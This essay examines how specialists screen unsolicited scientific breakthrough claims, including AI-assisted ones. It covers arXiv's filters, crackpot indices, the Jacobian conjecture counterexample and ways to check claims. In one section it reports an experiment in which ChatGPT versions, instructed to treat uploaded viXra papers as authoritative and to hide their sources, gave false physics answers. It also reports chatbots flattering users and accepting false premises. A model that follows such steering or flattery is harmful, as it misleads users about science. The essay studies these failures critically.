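Clapham had also posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, the online archive where physicists and mathematicians share preprints. The most recent 40 were in the general physics category, and the physicists in Collins's survey had not read them.

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 so that researchers could communicate with one another. About 70% to 80% of physics journal papers now appear there first. In *Automating the Horae*, Reyes-Galindo (2016) investigated how the archive keeps out work that its users would not want to read. He interviewed Ginsparg and five of the moderators, who are specialists and mostly unpaid. He also interviewed or wrote to people whom arXiv had turned away, as well as Phil Gibbs, who founded an alternative archive called viXra ("arXiv" backwards). Professional physicists generally consider its papers of no interest.

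At the time arXiv received about 100,000 submissions a year and had a technical staff of fewer than six, so software did much of the sorting. One program, the subject classifier, looks only at technical words and uses Bayes' rule to work out which field a paper belongs to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "superconductivity" makes up one word in 500 in papers on solid materials and one in 50,000 in papers on cosmology. Each time the word appears, the odds that the paper is about solid materials rather than cosmology go up by a factor of 100. The program does this for every technical word and every field. (Computer scientists call the method naive Bayes, because it treats each word as independent evidence, which is not quite true.)

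Ginsparg built the classifier to sort papers by subject. Occasionally it couldn't place one, and when he checked, the paper would be fringe work. This surprised him because the program seemed to be detecting quality, which he hadn't designed it to do. He attributed this to the tendency of people outside a field to mix terms from unrelated fields.

A second program ignores technical words and counts the most common ones, such as "the" and "of". Ginsparg said he had inadvertently built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". People trained in a field pick up its style, including how often it uses these words. Outsiders usually don't, so their papers stand out.

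Neither program tests whether a paper is right. A sound paper that combined two distant fields could be as hard for the classifier to categorize as a bad one. The style filter has probably become much less useful since Reyes-Galindo's study, because a chatbot trained on physics papers can write in the style that outsiders used to lack.

When arXiv's software flags a paper, a moderator can post it as submitted, move it to another specialist category, move it to general physics, or reject it. Moderators look for familiar names, standard topics and methods, and appropriate references, and they read very few papers in full. Their instructions are to accept a paper when in doubt. One moderator thought he had rejected three to five papers in ten years. ArXiv rejected just under 1% of all physics submissions outright from July 2014 to June 2015, according to an analysis cited by Reyes-Galindo.

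This percentage understates how much arXiv keeps out. Since 2004 a new author without a suitable affiliation has needed an endorsement from established users, and many amateurs never get as far as submitting a paper. The figure also leaves out papers that moderators moved to general physics. Collins and colleagues put these at about 30 a month, compared with about 3,500 in the specialist physics categories. Physicists know general physics as the place for papers by people with some credentials that no specialist group wants to read, and users online have called it a "trash bin", but to the public it looks like any other category.

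Reyes-Galindo describes an author he calls Sisyphus, who had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities. Sisyphus had been applying an unusual kind of mathematics to physics since the 1970s, and for a long time he posted without trouble in arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics. Then he submitted a paper that he believed solved one of the field's biggest mysteries. He says arXiv rejected it because he had been writing such papers for decades and there was no reason to keep posting them. When a related paper later appeared in a conference volume, arXiv put it in general physics. This is Sisyphus's own account, and it doesn't show whether the mathematics was any good, but the reason he remembers concerns his record and not a mistake in the paper.

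Excluded authors often call this censorship. Ginsparg has said that arXiv screened submissions from the start, and its general physics category dates from 1996. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) oversimplifies this history by describing arXiv as an open forum until the endorsement rule arrived in 2004. It says that "exotic" papers had made up at most 5% of the total before then. Ginsparg also rejected the accusation, from the Nobel laureate Brian Josephson among others, that arXiv blacklists particular authors, but he agreed that the software flags topics physicists consider long settled.

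The software and the moderators also influence each other, which is a less visible problem. Moderators see the classifier's results before they decide, and their decisions help train later versions of it. If moderators were wrongly dismissive of some kind of paper, the classifier could learn the same bias and reinforce theirs. Even so, most of the excluded authors Reyes-Galindo consulted, including Gibbs, conceded that arXiv works well most of the time.

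### Whether a language model can judge what to read

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use the Clapham case to argue that a chatbot can't replace the specialist contacts an outsider lacks. They say that experts ignore fringe papers mainly on the basis of tacit knowledge, which experts pick up in small groups and mostly by talking. A language model learns from written text and takes no part in those conversations. It can therefore tell a fringe idea from a promising one only by copying judgements that people have already written down, and none exist for a really new idea.

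Collins and Thorne also make the broader claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more of what they know. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers were analysed considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne had discarded four other human answers, one of which was a bare "yes", so the contrast is slightly less clear than it looks.

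The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have already discussed in writing. GPT-5.4 Pro proved Problem 1196 by a route that the specialists had all missed, and Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had no earlier proof to copy.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal science", in which researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They accept that machines could contribute to such work, and give molecular biology as an example. They also say that it is limited only by time and resources, not by any need for creativity. Mathematics resembles hypernormal science in that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and Lean can check one. But time and resources do not seem to have been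 the only limits on the problem Lichtman worked on, since he got stuck until a model found a different way to begin.

Ginsparg's programs cast doubt on the narrower claim, about recognising fringe work. They had no access to anyone's conversations and picked out fringe papers just by counting words, and he thought they did it better than some moderators. Experts' tacit knowledge evidently shows in what they write, even if no expert could list the signs. Several of Collins's eight reasons can also be checked from written records. A chatbot that can search the internet can look up an author's publications, find out who else writes for the journal and count the self-citations.

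Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They reply that such statistical criteria would rule out all innovation, because almost nobody has written about an idea when it is new. This is a fair worry, but it applies to people too. The physicists in Collins's survey used "never heard of the author" as a criterion, even though it also works against newcomers.

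Part of the argument still holds, because judging whether a claim is relevant, meaning worth specialists' time, is different from judging whether it is correct. A Lean proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² is correct, but no mathematician needs to read it. Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves was wrong, but it was worth investigating, and a field grew out of it.

The results of 2026 are mainly evidence that models can find correct answers. Other people had posed the best-known problems, and mathematicians already thought they were worth solving. Lean could confirm Barreto's first proof of Problem 728, but it couldn't determine which version of the question Erdős had meant. Collins and Thorne think such judgements depend on knowing a community from the inside, and they may well be right. The mathematical results show that solving a set problem doesn't require these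 judgements, but they don't show that models are bad at them.

For an amateur, the difference matters most in fields where checking a result takes a long time. If Lean has accepted a proof for a problem on Bloom's list, and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem, a specialist has little need to wonder whether the sender is a crank. Clapham's readers had no such check. Finding exactly where his physics went wrong would have taken them a long time, so they judged his work by his journal and his record. Someone with a new theory of physics is in Clapham's position today, with or without a chatbot.

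### Steering a chatbot with fringe papers

Collins and Thorne then joined two Cardiff physicists and a software specialist to see how easily fringe papers could change a chatbot's answers. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), they built two custom versions of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for questions about the fine structure constant. This constant is a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts it, which makes it a favourite subject for speculation.

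The physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, chose ten papers from viXra on each subject, and the team uploaded them as reference documents without retraining the model. The model's instructions were to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead a reader back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and setting up each chatbot took a few hours more.

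Grote and Sutton wrote 11 questions for the custom versions and ordinary ChatGPT to answer, then each scored every answer out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the custom version averaged 1.4. On the five about the fine structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.8, while the custom version's scores were at or near zero. When asked whether the constant could be derived from the best way of packing objects together, ordinary ChatGPT said the idea had no theoretical basis, while the custom version said yes and described several constructions. The gravitational-wave version agreed that LIGO had detected real signals but said they were not ripples in spacetime.

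The two physicists had chosen the fringe papers, so they could probably tell which chatbot had written each answer, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. A more serious limitation is that the team did not test any ordinary readers. The researchers who were not physicists say they could not have spotted the wrong answers without help. This makes it plausible that other people would believe those answers, but does not show that they would.

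Collins and colleagues present the experiment as a warning that someone could deliberately build a misleading chatbot, and it supports that warning well. It is much weaker evidence that language models can't recognise fringe science. The researchers had instructed the custom versions to trust the viXra papers and make no comparisons, and the answers show that they followed those instructions. Without those instructions, the same model gave answers that both physicists marked as mostly correct. To test whether the model can recognise fringe science, the researchers could have given it a mix of unlabelled arXiv and viXra papers and compared its sorting with that of specialists.

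An informal test in the same paper comes closer to what happens to people like Brooks. The team told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write it up for a physics journal. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low. The limit on neutron stars is in any textbook on the subject, so a lack of access to physicists' conversations is a poor explanation for missing it. More likely, the models did what the user had asked without questioning the premise.

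## Is it reasonable to ignore an unsolicited breakthrough?

Anyone who receives a claimed breakthrough from a stranger has to decide whether it deserves their time, as the physicists who received Clapham's paper did. In October 2026 a science writer argued publicly that it is usually reasonable to ignore such claims.

### The argument for ignoring

4gravitons (2026), in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong*, was answering readers of an article about using AI on a publishable physics problem. Some of them had written in about AI-assisted breakthroughs of their own. The blogger is a former physicist who now works as a science journalist, and the argument goes roughly like this:

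- Most claims of this kind are false. (The post mostly assumes this, though it mentions that journals and arXiv's moderators had not accepted the readers' results.)
- Scientists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can judge any particular idea.
- Those people are easy to find, because they write the papers on the subject.
- Someone with a real result will usually have read those papers, and so will know whom to ask.
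- Someone who writes to the wrong person has probably not read them, and is more likely to be mistaken.

A breakthrough that arrives in the wrong inbox is therefore less likely to be real than one that arrives in the right inbox. Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one true claim for every 1,000 false ones, and that 80% of people with false claims write to the wrong person, compared with 20% of people with true ones. The odds that a misdirected claim is true are then

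$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = \frac{1}{4000},$$

or 1 to 4,000. Out of five true claims and 5,000 false ones, one true claim and 4,000 false ones go to the wrong person. The other four true claims and 1,000 false ones go to the right person, at odds of 1 to 250.

The reasoning is valid, but the misdirected letter has little effect on the conclusion. A reader who ignores claims at odds of 1 to 4,000 would probably also ignore them at 1 to 250. If the prior odds were 1 to 10, a misdirected letter would lower them only to 1 to 40, and a specialist with time to spare might well take a look.

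Five independent cues of the same strength would multiply the odds by (1/4)⁵, or about 1/1,000, and bring them down to one in a million. But these cues tend to occur together. Someone who never reads papers in a field will probably also cite few of them, use words in non-standard ways and write to the wrong person. If the five cues always occurred together, they would multiply the odds by only 1/4.

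The weakest premise in the argument for ignoring these claims is that someone with a real result will have read the earlier papers on the problem. Before chatbots, it was hard to prove something new without learning what others had tried. But Price's proof for Problem 1196 was correct even though he knew nothing of the problem's history. Knowing whom to ask is also becoming a weaker sign of competence, since a chatbot can name the specialists in any field within a minute.

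The blogger behind 4gravitons has another reason for not reading these letters, which doesn't depend on how likely the claims are to be true. The blogger no longer follows physics closely enough to check a result, even in areas they used to research. Even a journalist who could check it would need an independent expert to vouch for the work before an editor would publish anything about it. Sending a claim to someone who can't check it is a waste of time even if the claim is true. That justifies a journalist in ignoring such letters, but not a specialist who could check them.

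### Lists of warning signs

Specialists have often tried to write down the signs they use to judge such claims. *The Crackpot Index*, which Baez published in 1998, is a half-joking system for scoring revolutionary contributions to physics. Every author starts with −5 points. Each statement widely agreed to be false adds one point, each vacuous statement adds two, and each new term without a proper definition adds 10. Comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete testable predictions.

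A polite paper with 20 false statements would therefore score 15, while a paper with no false statements and one comparison to Galileo would score 35. This scoring makes some sense as a guide to whether the author will listen to criticism, which matters to someone deciding whether to reply, but little sense as a measure of whether a claim is true.

Caldwell's *The PrimePages' Crackpot index* adapts the system for a mailing list about prime numbers and subtracts five points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. Such a rule puts amateurs with no publication record at a disadvantage, whatever they have written.

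In January 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He admitted that the author's name plays some role, but he saw a danger of elitism, so he used only signs in the paper itself.

The first of Aaronson's ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong is that the authors don't use TeX, the software in which nearly all mathematicians typeset their papers. He estimated that this sign alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Other signs are that the argument conflicts with a known impossibility result or proves too much. For example, a paper may claim to show that a hard problem has no fast solution, using steps that apply equally well to an easy problem that does have one. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit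 on what certain algorithms can do, and he could later reject papers that violated it without reading them, because his proof already refuted them.

Aaronson's remaining signs need more judgement, and people can disagree about them even when a paper is correct. He looks for a new idea, for use of earlier work, and for techniques that seem powerful enough for the problem. One reader commented that a celebrated 2002 proof, which showed that a computer can quickly tell whether a number is prime, would fail all three tests. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a big new idea in it straight away.

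A more recent list is meant for the person who makes the claim. Eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, wrote it for the discussion forum LessWrong. It includes the following signs:

- A chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation, or with its memory turned on.
- The chatbot has done some of the work, such as writing code or putting ideas into mathematical terms.
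- The subject is physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography or consciousness, often several of them at once.
- The person has not published peer-reviewed research in the area.
- Words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence" keep appearing.
- The chatbot talks about how brilliant the person is, or gives assurances that they are not crazy.

Brooks matches nearly all of these. Price matches several too, since ChatGPT wrote his proof, the subject was mathematics, and he had published nothing in the field. Unlike Price, Brooks had a long, flattering conversation with a chatbot, but the recipient of an email usually can't see that. Eggsyntax also warns against dismissing an idea just because a language model was involved.

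The lists mix signs about content with signs about manner, and chatbots have affected the two very differently:

| Warning sign | What it concerns | Its value now |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with a proven impossibility result | Content | Unchanged |
| Would also prove something false | Content | Unchanged |
| Makes no testable predictions | Content | Largely unchanged, since someone can still test any predictions a chatbot adds |
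| Uses new terms without defining them | Content | Lower, because a chatbot can write definitions that only sound exact |
| Cites no earlier work | Partly both | Much lower, because a chatbot can add references |
| Not typeset in TeX | Manner | Almost none |
| Misspelt names and words in capitals | Manner | Almost none |
| Boasts about the result's importance | Manner | Possibly higher, because chatbots often encourage it |

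The TeX test becomes less useful as more wrong papers pass it. Suppose 98% of correct papers use TeX. On Aaronson's estimate, at most 40% of wrong ones did in 2008, so seeing TeX multiplied the odds that a paper was correct by at least 2.45 (0.98/0.40). If chatbots now typeset 95% of wrong papers in TeX, seeing TeX multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The same applies to fluent English and tidy code.

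More impressive signs of rigor can also be misleading. *P v NP Papers Galore* (Fortnow, 2025) discusses the many people who believe they have settled the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. One commenter claimed to have proved that computers can't, in 12 papers totaling more than 100,000 words. The work discussed the known obstacles to such a proof and supposedly came with a version checked in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. Another reader opened the Coq file and found that the main theorem had the right name but stated only "True", which Coq will always accept. The claimant replied that the complete version was stored elsewhere.

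By the standards of 2008, this work's length, vocabulary and apparent computer check would have made it look far more serious than a typical email. But a quick look at the theorem was enough to see that the file proved nothing.

### The Jacobian conjecture post

In July 2026, a post on the social network X claimed that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture dated from 1939 and was among the best-known open problems in algebra. The post had nearly every stylistic sign of a false claim. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post's wording.

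The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. Such a map is invertible if another polynomial map undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map has an inverse near each point. The conjecture said that a map whose determinant is a non-zero constant must be invertible everywhere.

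The post gave a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the coordinates, the three components of the new point are

$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$

$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$$

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, and the first component comes to −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes longer to work out, but the calculation is routine for a computer.

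Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", although the map itself looks like a miracle. For a map of this kind, as many as 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out. A specialist judging by plausibility alone would have had good reason to bet against it. (The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.)

The post was by a professional mathematician. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies him as Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, who had used Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map.

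Other people checked the result within hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that it had been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos and colleagues confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July, and checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared the same day.

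Alpöge's reputation may be why so many people looked so quickly, so the episode doesn't show that they would have listened to a stranger. But they could check his three formulas with arithmetic, without trusting him, and the same arithmetic would have settled the matter if an unknown teenager had posted them. When a claim is this easy to check, a reader has little reason to study its spelling.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source, probably because its training text was older than the result. Someone who screened their mail by asking a chatbot whether each claim was already known to be true would have wrongly dismissed this one. It would have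 been much better to check the formulas by hand or give them to the chatbot and ask it to calculate.

### The case for listening

In *Fringe Theories* (2024), the philosopher Laura Gradowski argues that intolerance of fringe theories harms science, citing historical cases in which scientists ridiculed or neglected an idea that later became mainstream.

Her main example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener, who had trained as an astronomer and worked as a meteorologist, proposed in the early 1910s that the continents move. Geologists mocked the idea for decades, published little about it between 1930 and 1960, and accepted it only around 1967. They later said the delay had held back work on predicting earthquakes and volcanic activity.

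Ordinary witnesses have also struggled to be believed. Between 1915 and 1993, sailors reported 235 "milky seas", in which the water glowed as far as they could see. Scientists routinely dismissed these reports as hallucinations until researchers confirmed one in old satellite images in 2005. Such neglect did much more harm in medicine. Doctors refused to believe that they carried childbed fever on their hands, and their refusal allowed decades of deadly infections.

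Gradowski also objects to treating outsider status as a reason to dismiss a theory. Nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from people outside the field or outside any institution. She adds that the failure of most other fringe theories is weak evidence against them, because scientists never gave them a proper chance. Scientists can tolerate a theory without believing it, and she thinks this would require few resources, since fringe researchers mostly fund their own work and scientists could stop putting effort into shaming them.

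Ignoring people because they lack connections can also be unfair to them, regardless of the effect on science. A graduate student can ask a supervisor whom to write to, but an isolated amateur has nobody to ask and may not understand the papers well enough to tell whose work is relevant. In the invented example, one in five people with a true result writes to the wrong person, and their letters go unread because of what other people have sent.

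Silence also makes it harder for outsiders to improve. A commenter under Aaronson's list had published five physics papers that nobody cited. He complained that because he was unknown, no one read his work or told him what was wrong with it, so he made little progress. He praised the few academics who had sent even two substantive lines.

### Kurt Heegner's proof

A case from mathematics is harder to explain away, because the result was a proof, which experts could have checked at the time. Kurt Heegner, born in Berlin in 1893, worked on electronics and mathematics and never held a university appointment. Patterson calls him a private scholar in *The life of Kurt Heegner*.

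In 1952 Heegner published a proof about factorisation. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail once the square root of a negative number is added to the system. With √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down any further. Mathematicians knew of nine such systems that keep unique factorisation. Gauss had suspected in 1801 that such lists were complete. In 1934 two mathematicians showed that at most one more system could exist, and Heegner proved that there was none.

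A reviewer of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) wrote in 1954 that he couldn't understand the proofs in several places. The mathematician Samuel Patterson reviewed the paper again in 2011 and judged that neither of the original reviewers had made much effort to follow the argument.

Mathematicians came to believe that Heegner's proof had a gap. The usual explanation was that it relied on an unproved conjecture. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, calls that explanation "absolutely false" and recalls that people at a 1963 conference reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. Heegner died in early 1965. The next year, Harold Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem, and interest in Stark's proof led several mathematicians to return to Heegner's paper, which they found essentially correct.

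Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes the style of Heegner's paper as "amateurish and rather mystical", and says it was perhaps not surprising that nobody tried very hard to understand it. But he says that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, the book Heegner relied on, well enough to appreciate his work. The paper contained the beginnings of a method that Birch and others later turned into an important part of number theory.

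According to Patterson's review, some of the scepticism was justified because Heegner's writing was terse, his terms were old-fashioned, and the published theory he built on contained mistakes. But Patterson suspects that leading German mathematicians might have tried harder if Heegner had been an established figure rather than an "eccentric outsider".

Heegner would have passed the test that 4gravitons proposes. He had read the specialist literature closely and published his proof in a journal that specialists read. Even so, people who trusted a rumour about the proof saw no need to look at it themselves.

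### Limited attention, survivorship and false hope

Specialists can't read everything they are sent. Fortnow, who has written a book about P versus NP, receives about one supposed solution a month, and received seven in the two weeks before his April 2025 post. He says they never offer new insights. He usually replies once, but most senders write back, and one sent 41 follow-up emails. Agreeing to look at a claim may therefore lead to a long correspondence.

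Gradowski doesn't fully answer this question. Her minimum standard for tolerance is not interfering with other people's research, which a physicist can meet while deleting every unsolicited email. But she also counts inattention and neglect as quiet forms of intolerance, and asks scientists to work out the most charitable version of a fringe theory. That would take a great deal of specialists' time, which self-funded fringe researchers don't pay for.

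Her list of vindicated theories also suffers from survivorship bias, the problem Tao raised about AI proofs of Erdős problems. Gradowski makes this point by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at Columbus, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Suppose scientists have ridiculed ten revolutionary theories that were true and 10,000 that were false. A history book will describe the ten, so readers may think ridicule is a good sign, although only about one ridiculed theory in 1,000 was right.

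The same applies to her finding that successful fringe theories come from outsiders. If nearly all the failures come from outsiders too, being an outsider has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is no reason either to dismiss someone or to listen to them.

She is right that a theory can't succeed if nobody tests it, but scientists did some testing in her second example. Nineteenth-century naturalists suggested that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, and biologists called the idea absurd. Several researchers still looked for an effect of magnetism on birds between the 1920s and the 1960s, but found none. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel altered the magnetic field around some robins, and the birds changed direction to match. Prejudice may explain part of the delay, but the experiment was also difficult to get right.

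Most of the people on her list were, like Wegener, trained scientists working outside their own field, so their cases are weak evidence about amateurs with chatbots. The sailors are a better match, and they had an observation rather than a theory.

Survivorship bias can also hide the opposite error, dismissing a correct result. Historians know about Heegner because Stark and others went back to his paper. If nobody had, anyone who cited it would still call it a failed attempt. Nobody can count the correct results that readers dismissed and never revisited, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

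A polite reply can also hurt the sender. After weeks of praise from a chatbot, someone could easily take "this looks interesting" from a professor as confirmation, and spend months more on a theory the professor never read. 4gravitons worries that people who want to publish in a field but don't want to read about it are chasing importance rather than something they enjoy. The worry comes from experience, as the blogger spent years in academic physics pretending that not enjoying papers or talks was just part of the job. This may be good advice, but it doesn't fit everyone, since Price apparently enjoyed working through Erdős's problems without studying their history.

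Silence isn't always kinder than a reply, because a chatbot can explain it away, as ChatGPT did for Brooks. Caldwell recommends not responding in most cases, and responding gently otherwise. Recipients who briefly point out one specific error, or say they can't judge the work, would give a chatbot less to reinterpret than if they stayed silent or offered encouragement.

### Narrower classes and the cost of a first check

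"Unsolicited breakthroughs" is too broad a category for a useful base rate. Claimed solutions to P versus NP have an extremely poor record, but Fortnow's inbox alone isn't enough to show how poor. Suppose he has received 240 over 20 years, all of them wrong. If one in 80 such claims were right, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting 240 wrong ones in a row. An estimate like one in 1,000 has to be based on the combined experience of many specialists.

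By early 2026, AI-assisted attempts on Erdős problems were already succeeding 1% to 2% of the time. A specialist who learned in 2020 to expect nothing from amateurs' proofs is using an outdated base rate for these problems. Sweeping new theories of physics have had no comparable success, so scepticism about them is still well founded.

The cost of a first check varies even more than the base rate. If a fraction *p* of claims are true and each first check takes time *c*, a reader spends on average *c*/*p* for each true claim that turns up. With invented figures and 2,000 working hours in a year, this gives:

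| Share of claims that are true | First check | Time per true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | One eight-hour day | 16 working years |
| 1 in 4,000 | Five minutes | About eight working weeks |
| 1 in 50 | Five minutes | About four hours |

It would be unreasonable to ask a specialist to do the work in the top row. The work in the bottom row is a good use of an afternoon, and the work in the middle row might be worthwhile if several people shared it. These figures are based on a first check that never rejects a true claim, and they exclude the time needed to study the claims that pass.

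The recipient can often choose a check that takes little effort. When someone claims a fast method for a whole class of hard problems, Fortnow asks them to use it to crack a published encryption challenge or mine some bitcoin. Failing the test doesn't strictly refute the claim, because a method can be fast in the theoretical sense and still too slow in practice. But the test takes the sender's time instead of Fortnow's, and passing it would get anyone's attention.

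Ignoring Heegner delayed a theorem by 14 years, while ignoring the evidence on handwashing led to deaths. But validating a false medical claim can also kill. Gradowski herself mentions the South African government of Thabo Mbeki, which took seriously the theory that AIDS is not caused by a virus. By mainstream accounts, hundreds of thousands of people died who might have lived with antiviral drugs. High stakes are a reason to put more resources into checking a claim, but not to believe it on weaker evidence.

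Ignoring a claim does little harm if someone else is likely to look at it. Suppose ten specialists each ignore one true claim in five, at random. The chance that all ten ignore the same one is about one in ten million. If they all use the same cue, such as an odd style or an unknown name, the chance is one in five. Something similar happened to Heegner, whose readers had heard the same rumour about his proof. His paper also couldn't be checked in five minutes. Birch first saw it in 1966 and wasn't sure it was right until the end of 1967, because he had to read Weber first and his German wasn't good.

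## Checks that do not rely on the chatbot that helped

A specialist may spend five minutes on an unsolicited claim of a breakthrough, but the person making the claim can spend weeks checking it. Brooks spent weeks checking his, but it helped little because he used ChatGPT for nearly every check.

An independent check can't depend on the user's wishes or on the chatbot that helped. Asking the same chatbot again isn't independent, and neither is running a simulation the chatbot wrote if the user can't read the code. An expert's reply isn't an independent check either if the user lets the chatbot explain what the expert meant.

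Checks can also fail to be independent of each other. Two checks are fully independent if a false claim that has passed the first is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the second. Two language models trained on much the same text may overlook the same errors, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

### What passing a check is worth

Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is true, and that a check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The figures are only illustrative. Out of 100,000 claims, this leaves:

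| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one check | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After a second, fully independent check | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| After a second check with the same blind spots | 90 | 3,996 | 2.2% |

In the last row, the second check passes all the true claims that passed the first, but also 80% of the false ones.

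A claim that has passed one good check is therefore still probably false. The check multiplied the odds that the claim is true by 18 (0.90/0.05), but those odds started at 1 to 999. A second independent check also multiplies them by 18, while one that misses the same errors as the first multiplies them by only 1.25. The starting odds matter just as much. If one claim in 50 is true, which is about the success rate of AI-assisted attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026, one pass raises the chance to 27% and two independent passes raise it to 87%.

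Every extra check also rejects some true claims. Together, the two independent checks reject 19 of the 100 true claims. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a similar trade-off when language models grade proofs. Requiring every model to approve a proof lets through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote does, but it also rejects more good ones.

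### Asking a fresh model

The cheapest check is to ask a model that had no part in the claim. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* gives a procedure for this:

1. Choose a leading model that has never discussed the idea, ideally through a new account. Failing that, turn off memory and all personalisation.
2. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
3. Attach a document with the main claims and the evidence for them.
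4. Ask for a careful critical analysis, without presenting the work as your own. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this looks like real research or like someone who has been fooled. The model has to keep several hypotheses in mind and give each a probability.
5. Don't take the criticism back to the old chatbot, which may well explain it away. Ask the new model how to fix the problems, but keep the conversation short, because it could start agreeing too.

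The second step stops people from treating a good answer as decisive while dismissing a bad one as worthless. The fourth matters because models tend to encourage a person who presents an idea as their own. Gemini's first answer to Brooks's leading question was just as flattering as ChatGPT's.

The post doesn't measure how often this prompt produces the right verdict. The prompt's mention of people who have been fooled could also make a model too dismissive. To get a rough idea of how closely a model reads, users can plant a serious error in a copy of their document and see whether the model finds it in another new chat.

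### How often models misjudge proofs and papers

Researchers test AI reviewers in much the same way. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from slightly misquoted figures to abstracts that contradicted the paper. When the prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

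Asking a fresh model can be a fairly good test or hardly a test at all, depending on the model, its instructions and its tools. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's detection rate to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Letting Claude run code and look things up raised its detection of numerical errors from 79.1% to 91.1%. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But these were local errors in real research papers, and a theory whose central terms are meaningless may have no single line that a reviewer could flag.

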